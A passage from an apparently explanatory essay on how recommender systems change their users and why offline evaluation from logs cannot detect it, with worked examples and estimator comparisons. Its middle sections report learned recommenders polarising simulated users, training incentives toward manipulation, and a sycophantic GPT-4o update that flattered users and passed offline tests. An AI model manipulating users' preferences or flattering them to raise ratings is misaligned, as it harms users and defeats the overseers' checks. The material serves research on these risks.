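This helps a company avoid endless retraining, but it doesn't fix offline evaluation. A no-regret guarantee compares the algorithm with the best fixed model on data that other models produced, so it leaves out the steering term, as an offline estimate does. If a company runs such an algorithm for long enough, no fixed model would have done much better on its past data, but one might still do much better once deployed. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and cite work with examples in which a stable solution has the highest performative risk of any model.

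In a related result, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that online calibration, which keeps adjusting forecasts until they match how often events happen, naturally leads to stability but not to optimality. The proof assumes yes-or-no outcomes and predictions that affect only those outcomes, whereas a recommender can also change who visits.

A no-regret algorithm may need thousands of deployments, and a platform might manage only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo therefore give another algorithm for convex losses, again without any assumption about how people respond. The number of deployments it needs grows with the number of model parameters and only logarithmically with the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller factors,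 it needs about 5 deployments per parameter, while ordinary gradient descent needs about 10,000 in total. The new algorithm would therefore need about 100 deployments for a model with 20 parameters, but about 5 million for a model with a million parameters.

### When the policy changes the rules

The theory so far treats each data point separately, but a recommender serves the same user many times. Reinforcement learning, the study of choosing actions over many steps, uses states to describe how earlier interactions affect later ones. A viewer who has just watched five B clips is in a different state from one who has watched none, and fixed probabilities describe how each clip changes the viewer's state. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore represent satiation or taste formation, as long as these probabilities are the same under every policy.

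Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) drop that condition in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. For instance, viewers' beliefs about the algorithm may affect how they respond to a fifth B clip. If $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ is the long-run value of following policy $\pi$ under the rules that policy $\pi'$ produces, and $\pi_0$ is the logging policy, the identity becomes

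$$V^{\pi}_{\pi}=V^{\pi}_{\pi_0}+\big(V^{\pi}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi_0}\big)$$

An estimator that handles whole trajectories perfectly can recover the first term, which includes all the changes users would undergo under the old rules, but the term in brackets remains unknown.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, which we can fill in with numbers. Suppose a service shows a clip of type A with probability $\theta$ and otherwise one of type B, and that A earns $0.5-0.2\theta$ and B earns $0.5+0.2\theta$. Showing A more often makes users like B more and A less. Always showing B is stable and earns 0.5. Showing A a quarter of the time earns 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525. But when the service always shows B, both types earn 0.5, so even an evaluator who knew those earnings exactly would forecast 0.5 for the better policy. If the service did adopt that policy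 and then retrained, it would find that B earned more than A and go back to showing only B.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy when rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy and the service adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few combinations of state and action. The required penalty can far exceed the rewards. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts 90% as much as the one before), rewards with a sensitivity of only 0.001 and transitions that don't respond at all, their condition requires a penalty weight of about 7,600. With ten items to choose from, the penalty would be at least 3,800, while rewards of at most 1 per step could total no more than 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge without it, but the theorem gives little assurance about a realistic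 recommender.

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly in different directions, compares the values after the environment responds, and moves towards the better policies. They prove that it comes close to the optimum in a manageable number of steps, the first such guarantee for this problem. The guarantee requires rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy, every state to occur reasonably often under any policy, and a penalty that outweighs the environment's response. The value being optimized includes this penalty. The algorithm also needs data on how the environment responds to each altered policy, which the old log doesn't contain.

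### Data that depend on every past deployment

In the basic distribution map, the data depend only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same data, whatever the company ran in between. The Pandora experiment, in which listeners took more than a year to adjust, doesn't fit this assumption, and neither does the 30-day change in affinity from the taste-formation model.

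Farina and Perdomo describe several versions with memory. In a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, the data move part of the way towards their new distribution in each period:

$$\mathcal D_t=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal D_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathcal D(\theta_t)$$

Suppose the click rate on B would eventually fall from 32% to 26%, and $\alpha=0.1$ per week. After four weeks of showing only B, the data have moved $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of the way, and the click rate is still 29.9%. After 26 weeks it is 26.4%. The steering term for the new policy therefore depends on the time since deployment, so an evaluator has to specify how long after deployment the forecast applies.

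In this model, the data gradually return to their old state if the company goes back to its old policy. The experiment on X suggests that this can be wrong, since turning the algorithm off did not undo the effects of turning it on. A more general version lets the next distribution be any function of the current distribution and the deployed model, $\mathcal D_t=\text{Tr}(\mathcal D_{t-1},\theta_t)$. It can represent accounts that users followed under the old feed and never unfollowed. Another version, by Lee and Zrnic, mixes the deployed model's effect with a distribution that the model doesn't influence, so it can include passive drift.

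Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that depend on the deployment history in any way. After enough rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that arrived. But if a company had used a fixed model from the beginning, different data would have arrived, and the guarantee doesn't cover the model's loss on those data.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) also uses the version with a general function $\text{Tr}$, to study how well a model that changed a sample of people will do in the whole population. One example is a navigation company that tests a new model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the drivers in the test behave in ways that confirm the predictions, and everyone else then behaves in ways that defeat them. Rodemann and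 colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, assuming that the data respond continuously to the model. The limits depend partly on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour. In an application to German employment records, the guarantee weakened as a job centre assigned more people to training on the basis of its predictions. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

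The company in the paper's example uses the share of test drivers who changed route to estimate how many drivers would change route after full release. This works if both groups react alike. The creators in the clip example hardly reacted to a test on 1% of users, so their response rate would have been a poor predictor of what happened later.

### Causes and welfare

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, the distribution map is broad enough to include many other areas of machine learning as special cases. It is this broad because it doesn't specify what causes the distribution to change. A steering term of 0.06 could come from satiation, learned inattention or bad imitations by creators. The limit on the steering term doesn't identify the cause either, so an evaluator who wants a believable value for $\varepsilon$ has to go back to experiments on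 particular mechanisms, such as those at Google and Pandora.

The theory also doesn't determine whether a change is good for the people it affects. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models, and the same numbers can describe two groups of viewers. The service predicts that viewers in the first group will click with probability $0.5+\theta$ and those in the second with probability $0.5-\theta$. The actual probabilities are $0.5+m+s\theta$ and $0.5-m-s\theta$, where $m$ is how far each group's click probability originally was from one half and $s$ is how strongly the prediction influences clicks. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has $\theta=m/(1-s)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=m/(1-2s)$.

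When $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% click rate for the first group. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the actual rate when it is used is 77%. It still has a lower loss than the stable model (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes each person's behaviour easier to predict. "Optimal" means only that the service gets the lowest loss. Viewers might be glad of the change, indifferent to it or worse off.

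Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change a platform could cause in its users' data by choosing among a given set of actions. Under suitable conditions, a platform's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering. A regulator could use this measure to identify platforms that can change people substantially, but helpful and harmful changes of the same size count equally.

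If a company replaced clicks with a better measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, performative risk would still average over $\mathcal D(\theta)$, the users after the policy has affected them. A policy that lowered people's expectations could score well even if the same people would have objected to it beforehand.

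## Why a manipulative and a harmless recommender can look the same in the logs

If the clip service showed B every day, some users might end the month with tastes they never wanted. Here, a recommender is manipulative if it gains engagement by changing its users' preferences in a way they would have objected to beforehand. A recommender that leaves preferences alone is harmless in this respect. This definition is deliberately minimal, and many researchers would add to it.

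### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the dispute around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. If the clip service trains its system on total clicks, and people who come to love B click more, the system has an incentive to make them love B. But it may never learn to do so. The same behaviour can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained system could produce it by chance.

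Requiring intent would exclude such accidents. Under the paper's definition, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects intent with the Act's prohibition of manipulative techniques used "purposefully". Intent is difficult to measure because researchers have not agreed on how to detect it in a machine, or on how much of it should count.

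Covertness is the most common requirement in definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues instead that manipulation can work even on people who know about it and understand how it works.

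Whether a recommender harms someone depends on what would have happened without it. The person might have drifted to the left, to the right or to an extreme, and it isn't clear whether "without it" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more from them would be manipulative under that definition.

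Ashton and Franklin would instead ask which preferences users want to have. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would rather like them, because the dislike means missing out on good food. If a feed of mushroom recipes cured the dislike, that person would welcome the change. They call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Franklin and colleagues add that people also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that comes from learning but reject the same change if it comes from subliminal messages. The thin definition above follows this approach and shares a weakness that Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, which is that a recommender might change the meta-preferences too.

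A click log doesn't record what users knew about the recommender, what they wished they liked, or what they would have become without it, though a service could ask them. Even the simplest part of the definition, whether preferences change at all, can be impossible to determine from the log.

### Three accounts of the same four days

Suppose every user of the clip service joined on the first day of the four-day log. Under each of three accounts of their behavior, users click on 30% of A clips and 32% of B clips until they have seen B five days in a row.

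| Account | After five days of B in a row | Clicks from 30 days of B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Nothing changes | 9.6 |
| Conversion | Tastes flip for good, to 60% for B and 10% for A | 16.6 |
| Fatigue | The user tires and clicks on 10% of anything | 4.1 |

The first five B clips get 5 × 0.32 = 1.6 clicks under every account. The other 25 get 8 clicks if the rate stays at 32%, 15 if it rises to 60%, and 2.5 if it falls to 10%. Showing B every day is harmless under the steady account, but manipulative under the conversion account if users would have objected to the flip in their tastes.

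The log can't tell the service which account is true. Let $h_t$ be everything a user has seen and done before day $t$. Under account $k$, the probability of a particular four-day trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P_k(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{4}\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)\,p_k(r_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the coin toss, which is the same under every account. The second is the probability of the user's response, which differs between accounts only for users who have already seen five B clips in a row. Even on day four, nobody has seen more than three, so every factor is the same under all three accounts, and so is the product.

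Take the user whose record showed a click on B, then two A clips and another B clip without clicks. The probability of this record is (0.5 × 0.32) × (0.5 × 0.70) × (0.5 × 0.70) × (0.5 × 0.68), or about 0.67%, whichever account is true. Every other possible record also has the same probability under each account, and so does any log of independent users, whether it covers a thousand or a billion of them. Accounts that give the same probability to every possible log are called observationally equivalent.

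Wang, Gong and colleagues use a similar definition in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) for recommenders that infer a user's hidden circumstances from clicks. They prove that equivalent models can differ on which of a user's preferences are stable and which depend on circumstances, and that more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. They assume that the rule connecting circumstances with preferences stays the same after deployment, which excludes policies that change their users. Under that assumption, their equivalent models differ on hidden causes but predict the same clicks, whereas the three accounts of the clip service also predict different clicks.

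Users with different interests can also have identical logs. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A recommender can't tell them apart until it shows them something they respond to differently.

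### The smallest possible error

One might hope that a cleverer estimator could extract more from the log than the five one-step methods, which all forecast 9.6 clicks. But the equivalence of the accounts puts a limit on every method. Let $\hat V$ be any estimate of the 30-day total for B every day, calculated from the log in any way at all. Whatever number it turns out to be,

$$|\hat V-16.6|+|\hat V-4.1|\ \ge\ 16.6-4.1\ =\ 12.5$$

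because the distances from a point to the two ends of a line can't add up to less than the length of the line. Now average both sides over all the logs that chance could produce. The conversion and fatigue accounts give each log the same probability, so a single average covers both. The average error under the conversion account plus the average error under the fatigue account is therefore at least 12.5 clicks, and at least one of them must be 6.25 or more.

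An analyst could reach this limit by ignoring the data and always answering 10.35, halfway between the two totals. The usual forecast of 9.6 is 7 clicks too low under the conversion account and 5.5 too high under the fatigue account. The proof holds for logs of any size and for any method, however sophisticated. It also covers methods that use random numbers, if we average over those numbers as well.

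Confidence intervals have a similar limit. An interval that is right at least 95% of the time under each account must contain 16.6 in at least 95% of logs, and 4.1 in at least 95% of the same logs. It must therefore contain both values, and so be at least 12.5 clicks wide, in at least 90% of logs. The interval from the earlier table of checks, 0.30 to 0.34 clicks a day, is 9.0 to 10.2 clicks over a month, which contains neither value.

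### Two policies that separate on day five

The service might accept a rough forecast if it could still choose between candidate policies. Suppose it compares showing B every day with a "four-and-one" policy, which repeatedly shows B for four days and then A for one. Over 30 days, the four-and-one policy shows 24 B clips and 6 A clips. Nobody sees B five days in a row, so the policy never triggers the change in either the conversion or the fatigue account. It gets 24 × 0.32 + 6 × 0.30 = 9.48 clicks under all three accounts.

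| Account | B every day | Four-and-one |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9.6 | 9.48 |
| Conversion | 16.6 | 9.48 |
| Fatigue | 4.1 | 9.48 |

Both candidate policies would show B on each of the four logged days, so they match the same entries and give them the same importance weights. A reward model also makes the same predictions for both. Every off-policy estimator therefore gives them the same score for those four days, which is 1.28 clicks if the log has the exact rates. Weighting whole trajectories instead of single entries doesn't change this, because the policies also agree on every four-day sequence.

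The analyst knows that the schedules differ from day five. Under the stationarity premise, the 30-day forecasts are 9.6 clicks for showing B every day and 9.48 for the four-and-one policy. That gap of 0.12 clicks reflects the slightly lower click rate on A, and would be the same if nobody's tastes could change. The true gap is 7.12 clicks in favour of showing B every day under the conversion account, and 5.38 in favour of the four-and-one policy under the fatigue account.

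Two policies can look the same throughout the log even though only one of them later changes its users' tastes. Both may be simple enough to describe in one sentence, but reading the code doesn't help tell them apart because the missing information is about people.

### Longer logs, more variety and more policies

Real platforms keep logs for years, and a longer log would help distinguish these three accounts. If the coin toss had run for 30 days, about 357 of the 1,000 users would have had a run of five B clips with at least one day left afterwards. Their later clicks would show quite clearly whether their tastes had flipped, their interest had collapsed or nothing had happened.

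But if the change comes after 20 days of B in a row instead of five, there is only about a 0.5% chance that a 30-day log of 1,000 users includes anyone with such a run followed by at least one more day. A log of a million users would contain about five such people. Showing B every day for 30 days would now earn 12.4 clicks under the conversion account and 7.4 under the fatigue account, so with 1,000 users every estimator must still have an average error of nearly 2.5 clicks under at least one of them. The possible error is smaller than in the five-day case because the change affects only the last ten days, but it would be much larger if the service kept the policy for a year.

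A long log can also lack variety. The four-day log contains all 16 possible sequences, so it is as varied as it could be. A commercial log may cover years and still contain very little variety, because each user has seen mostly what one kind of policy would choose. For example, a thousand days of mixed clips may not be enough to learn how people respond to a month of one type.

The same problem can arise if preferences change gradually instead of flipping on the fifth day, because the traces in the log may be too small to notice. Suppose each B clip in a row raises a user's click rate on the next one by half a percentage point. After three B clips, the rate on the fourth is 33.5% instead of 32%. Only about 62 users in the log saw a fourth, so the standard error is about six points and the rise would be too small to detect. If the rise continued at the same pace for 30 days, showing a user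 B every day would earn 11.8 clicks. If each B clip lowered the rate by half a point instead, the total would be 7.4.

A log of 140,000 users would reduce this standard error to about half a point and make the effect visible. So the objection is right that gradual effects are easier to study. But the analyst would still have to decide whether the trend lasts for another 26 days, levels off or reverses, and four days of data aren't enough to determine that.

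The most promising reply is that companies have logs from many policies. In their work on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues train a model on past interactions to predict users' preferences under a new policy, and they test this method in simulation. The model must generalise to histories it has never seen, but they say there is reason for hope if the data come from many diverse policies, which they think is likely in practice. If one of the clip service's old policies had shown some users B for weeks, its log could rule out some of the accounts.

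Combining logs from old policies helps distinguish the three accounts only if the policies differed in the relevant way. If ten policies used different ranking formulas but all barred showing the same type more than four days in a row, their combined log would fit all three accounts equally well. If the policies ran in different years, an analyst would also have to separate their effects from passive drift.

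### When engagement rewards the change

Suppose the service learned that the conversion account is true. It would know that showing B every day earns 16.6 clicks and reverses people's tastes. If it judged candidates by clicks, it would choose to show B every day with more confidence than before.

So offline evaluation can fail in two ways. The log may not show that a policy will change its users, and the change may raise the policy's engagement score even if the change is known. Better data can correct the first failure but not the second. Under the fatigue account, better data would be enough, because a service that knew about the fatigue would reject B every day based on clicks alone. The second failure arises when the unwanted change makes people click more.

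Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whose feed can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea, so the first exposure counts as −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If the system adds up rewards as Bob experiences them at the time, its best policy is to convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

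Scoring policies by users' original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In the clip example, B every day still wins, scoring 9.6 against 9.48 for the four-and-one policy at the original rates of 30% for A and 32% for B. These rates only measure how much users liked each type of clip, and users can slightly prefer B without wanting to lose their taste for A. Original preferences can also be bad. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

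Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including these two. Each either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. They also point out that changing the story behind an example can change our verdict even when all the numbers stay the same. Most people would object to the conversion if the B clips promoted gambling, but the same rise from 32% to 60% would be welcome if the clips taught a language the user had long meant to learn.

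### How training can find such policies

An evaluator with the four-day log can't tell whether people convert, but a recommender that learns from live responses can find out by showing some of them B for five days and recording what they do next. Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding such opportunities because it optimizes for long-run reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated this. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from "strong left" to "strong right". It chose from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The strong-left user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which exposure to opposing views increased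 polarisation, though they describe their model of this effect as greatly simplified.

The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. The policy it learned for left-wing users had three overlapping phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to a user who now liked them more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user what that user already liked. It used the same strategies with partisan users who were not part of its training.

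The first seven recommendations alone show little except the recommender learning about its user, and a harmless system might begin in much the same way.

Polarising users also earned the recommender little extra reward. A simple policy that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy, which suggests that a company can't assume such policies are rare just because safer ones do nearly as well. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learning system can exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

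Their test for this behaviour, which they call exploiting user tampering, compares two versions of the recommender. One learns in the actual world, and the other learns the same way in a world where recommendations can't affect later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the actual recommender exploits its influence. Researchers can simulate both worlds, but a real platform has data only from the actual world.

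*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a system to maximize only the next click can fail as a precaution against manipulation. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a system wouldn't learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training, and gives simple tests of whether incentives stay hidden.

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. A program that considers only its immediate reward should defect, and under ordinary training the programs almost always did. Population-based training runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When this was added, programs in large populations often learned to cooperate. They didn't have to plan ahead, because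 those that happened to cooperate tended to collect higher rewards and so were copied.

Something similar happened in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and people used the service more the more they liked its top articles. Across 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and less change below that. One remedy was to move the programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

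As in the Q-learning study, the simulated users changed because the researchers programmed them to. More generally, a company that tries many versions of its recommender and keeps whichever does best in live use is doing something similar to population-based training, even if each version only predicts the next click. Carroll, Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push systems that optimize for the short term towards manipulative strategies that perform well over longer periods.

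Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, worry that nobody would recognise manipulative strategies. They compare three ways for a bar owner to sell more drinks: asking customers to buy another, putting up advertisements of people enjoying themselves, and handing out free, very salty snacks. The snacks are the hardest to recognise as a sales technique, because their effect is indirect and most customers don't see the purpose. Similarly, a social network that sells advertising for energy drinks could learn to show content that keeps people up late and then advertise to them when they are tired.

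One argument is that social networks already have what a system needs to find manipulative strategies: detailed data on users, learning methods powerful enough to produce strategies that people can't interpret, and quick feedback on what works. Game-playing programs are offered as support, such as one that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. These examples make it credible that a network could find manipulative strategies, but they aren't evidence that any network has. People also vary and change far more than a video game does, which should make their weaknesses harder to find.

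The problem in the clip example would remain even if engineers could explain every choice a recommender makes, because they would still need to know how people respond to a long series of those choices.

### A chatbot update that passed its tests

OpenAI's tests missed that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

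Before the launch, the offline evaluations, which were tests on fixed datasets and not off-policy estimates from logs, generally looked good. A small A/B test also suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update by 28 April.

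The case doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. OpenAI doesn't claim it did, and people may have enjoyed flattery just as much before the update. The fault also didn't depend on weeks of use. OpenAI says it had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and such a test might have caught the problem on the first day. The case therefore fits the second failure much better than the first, because the ratings rewarded behaviour that the company, on reflection, didn't want.

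In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the model's flattery, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but not if the chatbot has changed what they want.

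## Estimators that follow each user over time

Even when a log is long enough to include users who have seen B five days in a row, one-step estimators average those users' later responses with everyone else's. Trajectory estimators keep each user's days together, so a response to B on the sixth day in a row counts as evidence of how users respond to B after five days of it.

### Weighting whole trajectories

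As before, $h_t$ is the user's recorded history before day $t$. Let $z_t$ be the user's preferences on that day, which the log doesn't record. Under policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ together with a particular path of preferences $z$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau,z)=p(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)\;p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t,r_t)$$

Only the factor $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ belongs to the policy. The next factor describes how someone with these preferences responds to the clip, and the last describes how the clip and the response change the preferences. Both describe the user, so they are the same under the logging policy $\pi_0$ and cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

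$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau,z)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau,z)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The analyst can compute this weight from the propensities alone, without knowing what the preferences were or how they changed. If $G(\tau)$ is the user's total number of clicks, then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{log}}[\rho\,G]=\sum_{\tau,z}P_{\pi_0}(\tau,z)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau,z)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau,z)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_{\tau,z}P_\pi(\tau,z)\,G(\tau)$$

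The right-hand side is the average number of clicks per user under the target policy, including the effects of any change in taste. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a more general version. They use the same weights to estimate the whole distribution of users' click totals, so a service could also forecast what share of users would stop clicking. Their result holds even when parts of the user's state are hidden and responses depend on the distant past.

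The proof still needs a weaker form of the stationarity premise. Preferences may respond to a user's own history in any way, but the rules governing that response must be the same under both policies. If creators, friends or beliefs about the algorithm also react to the new policy, those rules change and the factors no longer cancel. The logging policy must also have based its choices only on what the log records, and it must have had some chance of producing every sequence that the target policy could produce. $T$ can't exceed the length of the log, so a four-day log can yield an unbiased estimate for the first four days of B but not for the fifth.

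Suppose the service has a ten-day log in which it showed each user B with probability 0.2 each day and A otherwise. Suppose also that the conversion account is true, so that five Bs in a row raise the click rate on B from 32% to 60%. Showing B every day would then earn an expected 5 × 0.32 + 5 × 0.60 = 4.6 clicks per user in ten days. Only 0.16% of users in the log see B five days in a row, so the average click rate on B is still almost exactly 32%, and a one-step estimator forecasts 3.2 clicks. The trajectory estimator's forecast, averaged over all the logs the service could have collected this way, is 4.6.

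### What long sequences cost

Individual estimates vary enormously around that average. A user who saw B on all ten days has a weight of $(1/0.2)^{10}=5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, and everyone else has a weight of zero. Only one user in 9.8 million sees B every day, so about nine in ten logs of a million users contain no such user and give an estimate of zero. If a log contains one such user, who clicked five times, the estimate is 49 clicks in ten days.

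This failure is at least easy to detect, because the mean weight should be close to one and here it is either zero or about ten. The same check could not detect a policy-induced shift in the one-step setting.

Per-decision weighting reduces the variation. A click on day three can't depend on the clips the user sees from day four onwards, so it needs only the first three ratios, whose product is 125:

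$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{ij}\mid h_{ij})}{\pi_0(a_{ij}\mid h_{ij})}\Big)\,r_{it}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives conditions under which the variance of this estimator grows only polynomially with the number of steps, instead of exponentially. In the clip example, each extra day still multiplies the variance by about five, because the target policy always picks the item that the logging policy picked least.

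*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* warns that exponential growth may be unavoidable when responses can depend on the whole past. If the tenth B might have an effect that no shorter run would reveal, only people who saw ten Bs can provide evidence about it.

Researchers who build recommenders for long-run effects seldom attempt this kind of evaluation. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, searched major conferences from 2017 to October 2022 and found 39 papers that used reinforcement learning to recommend sequences of items. Of the 24 that included offline evaluation, 22 tested whether the system could predict the next item a user had interacted with. That test doesn't measure how a recommendation affects the user's later behaviour, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning. Deffayet and colleagues also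 warn against training and evaluating a system with the same importance weights, because the errors in training and evaluation are then correlated. In an extreme case, the system looks optimal however badly it performs.

### Summarising the past in a state

Under the conversion account, a click depends only on today's clip and on whether the user has ever had five Bs in a row. The exact order of the user's ten clips doesn't otherwise matter. If the analyst knows this, a log of a million users contains enough data to distinguish a click rate of 60% from one of 32%, because it includes about 830 showings of B to people who have already converted.

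Markov-state methods exploit such knowledge. They assume that a recorded state $s$ summarises everything about the past that affects the user's next response and next state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting single steps by how often each policy visits each state, instead of weighting whole trajectories. If $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_0(s)$ are the shares of user-days spent in state $s$ under the target and logging policies, each reward gets the weight

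$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

Let the state be the number of B clips the user has just seen in a row, with a permanent marker for anyone who has reached five. If users see B every day, they are marked on days six to ten, so half of all user-days are marked, compared with 0.0416% in the log. The weight for a B clip shown to a marked user is therefore (0.5 / 0.000416) × 5, or about 6,000, which is large but far below 9.8 million.

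The results below are for ten days of B under the conversion account, where the true total is 4.6 clicks.

| Method | Largest weight | Average estimate | Standard error with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step weighting | 5 | 3.2 | 0.004 |
| Whole-trajectory weighting | 9.8 million | 4.6 | 15 |
| Per-decision weighting | 9.8 million | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| State weighting, recording runs of B | 6,000 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
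| State weighting, recording only yesterday's clip | 25 | 3.2 | 0.009 |

In the last row, the state omits the preference. Most people in the log who saw B yesterday have never had five Bs in a row, so their responses to another B are those of unconverted users. Under the target policy, everyone has converted from day six onwards. The estimator treats the two groups as the same because their recorded state is the same, and its tiny standard error makes the wrong answer look trustworthy. Chandak and colleagues, in their work on active and passive change, give the need for the true state as one reason for not using Markov-state methods. A recommender's log doesn't contain the full state because it doesn't record users' preferences.

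An analyst who puts the user's entire history into the state to be safe ends up with per-decision weighting again, because each state then occurs only after one exact sequence and the visitation ratio becomes the product of the earlier importance ratios. The smaller weights come from assuming that some differences in history don't matter, and that assumption is hard to check with a log that rarely contains long runs of B.

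The state in this example depends only on which clips the service showed, so the service can calculate how often each policy would visit each state. If the state also depended on clicks or moods, the analyst would have to estimate the visitation ratios from the log, which *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* describes as very difficult.

### Correcting for the calendar

Another group of methods deals with change over time but doesn't follow individual users. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, study what happens to inverse propensity scoring when tastes drift. They assume that a policy's value changes by at most $k$ from one time step to the next. Standard IPS averages over the whole log, so its estimate lags behind the current value. They show that the bias after $t$ steps is at most

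$$\frac{k(t-1)}{2}$$

This limit grows as the log gets longer, and the error equals the limit when the trend is steady. If the click rate falls by 0.05 percentage points a day, an estimate from 100 days of records is about 2.5 points too high for the last day.

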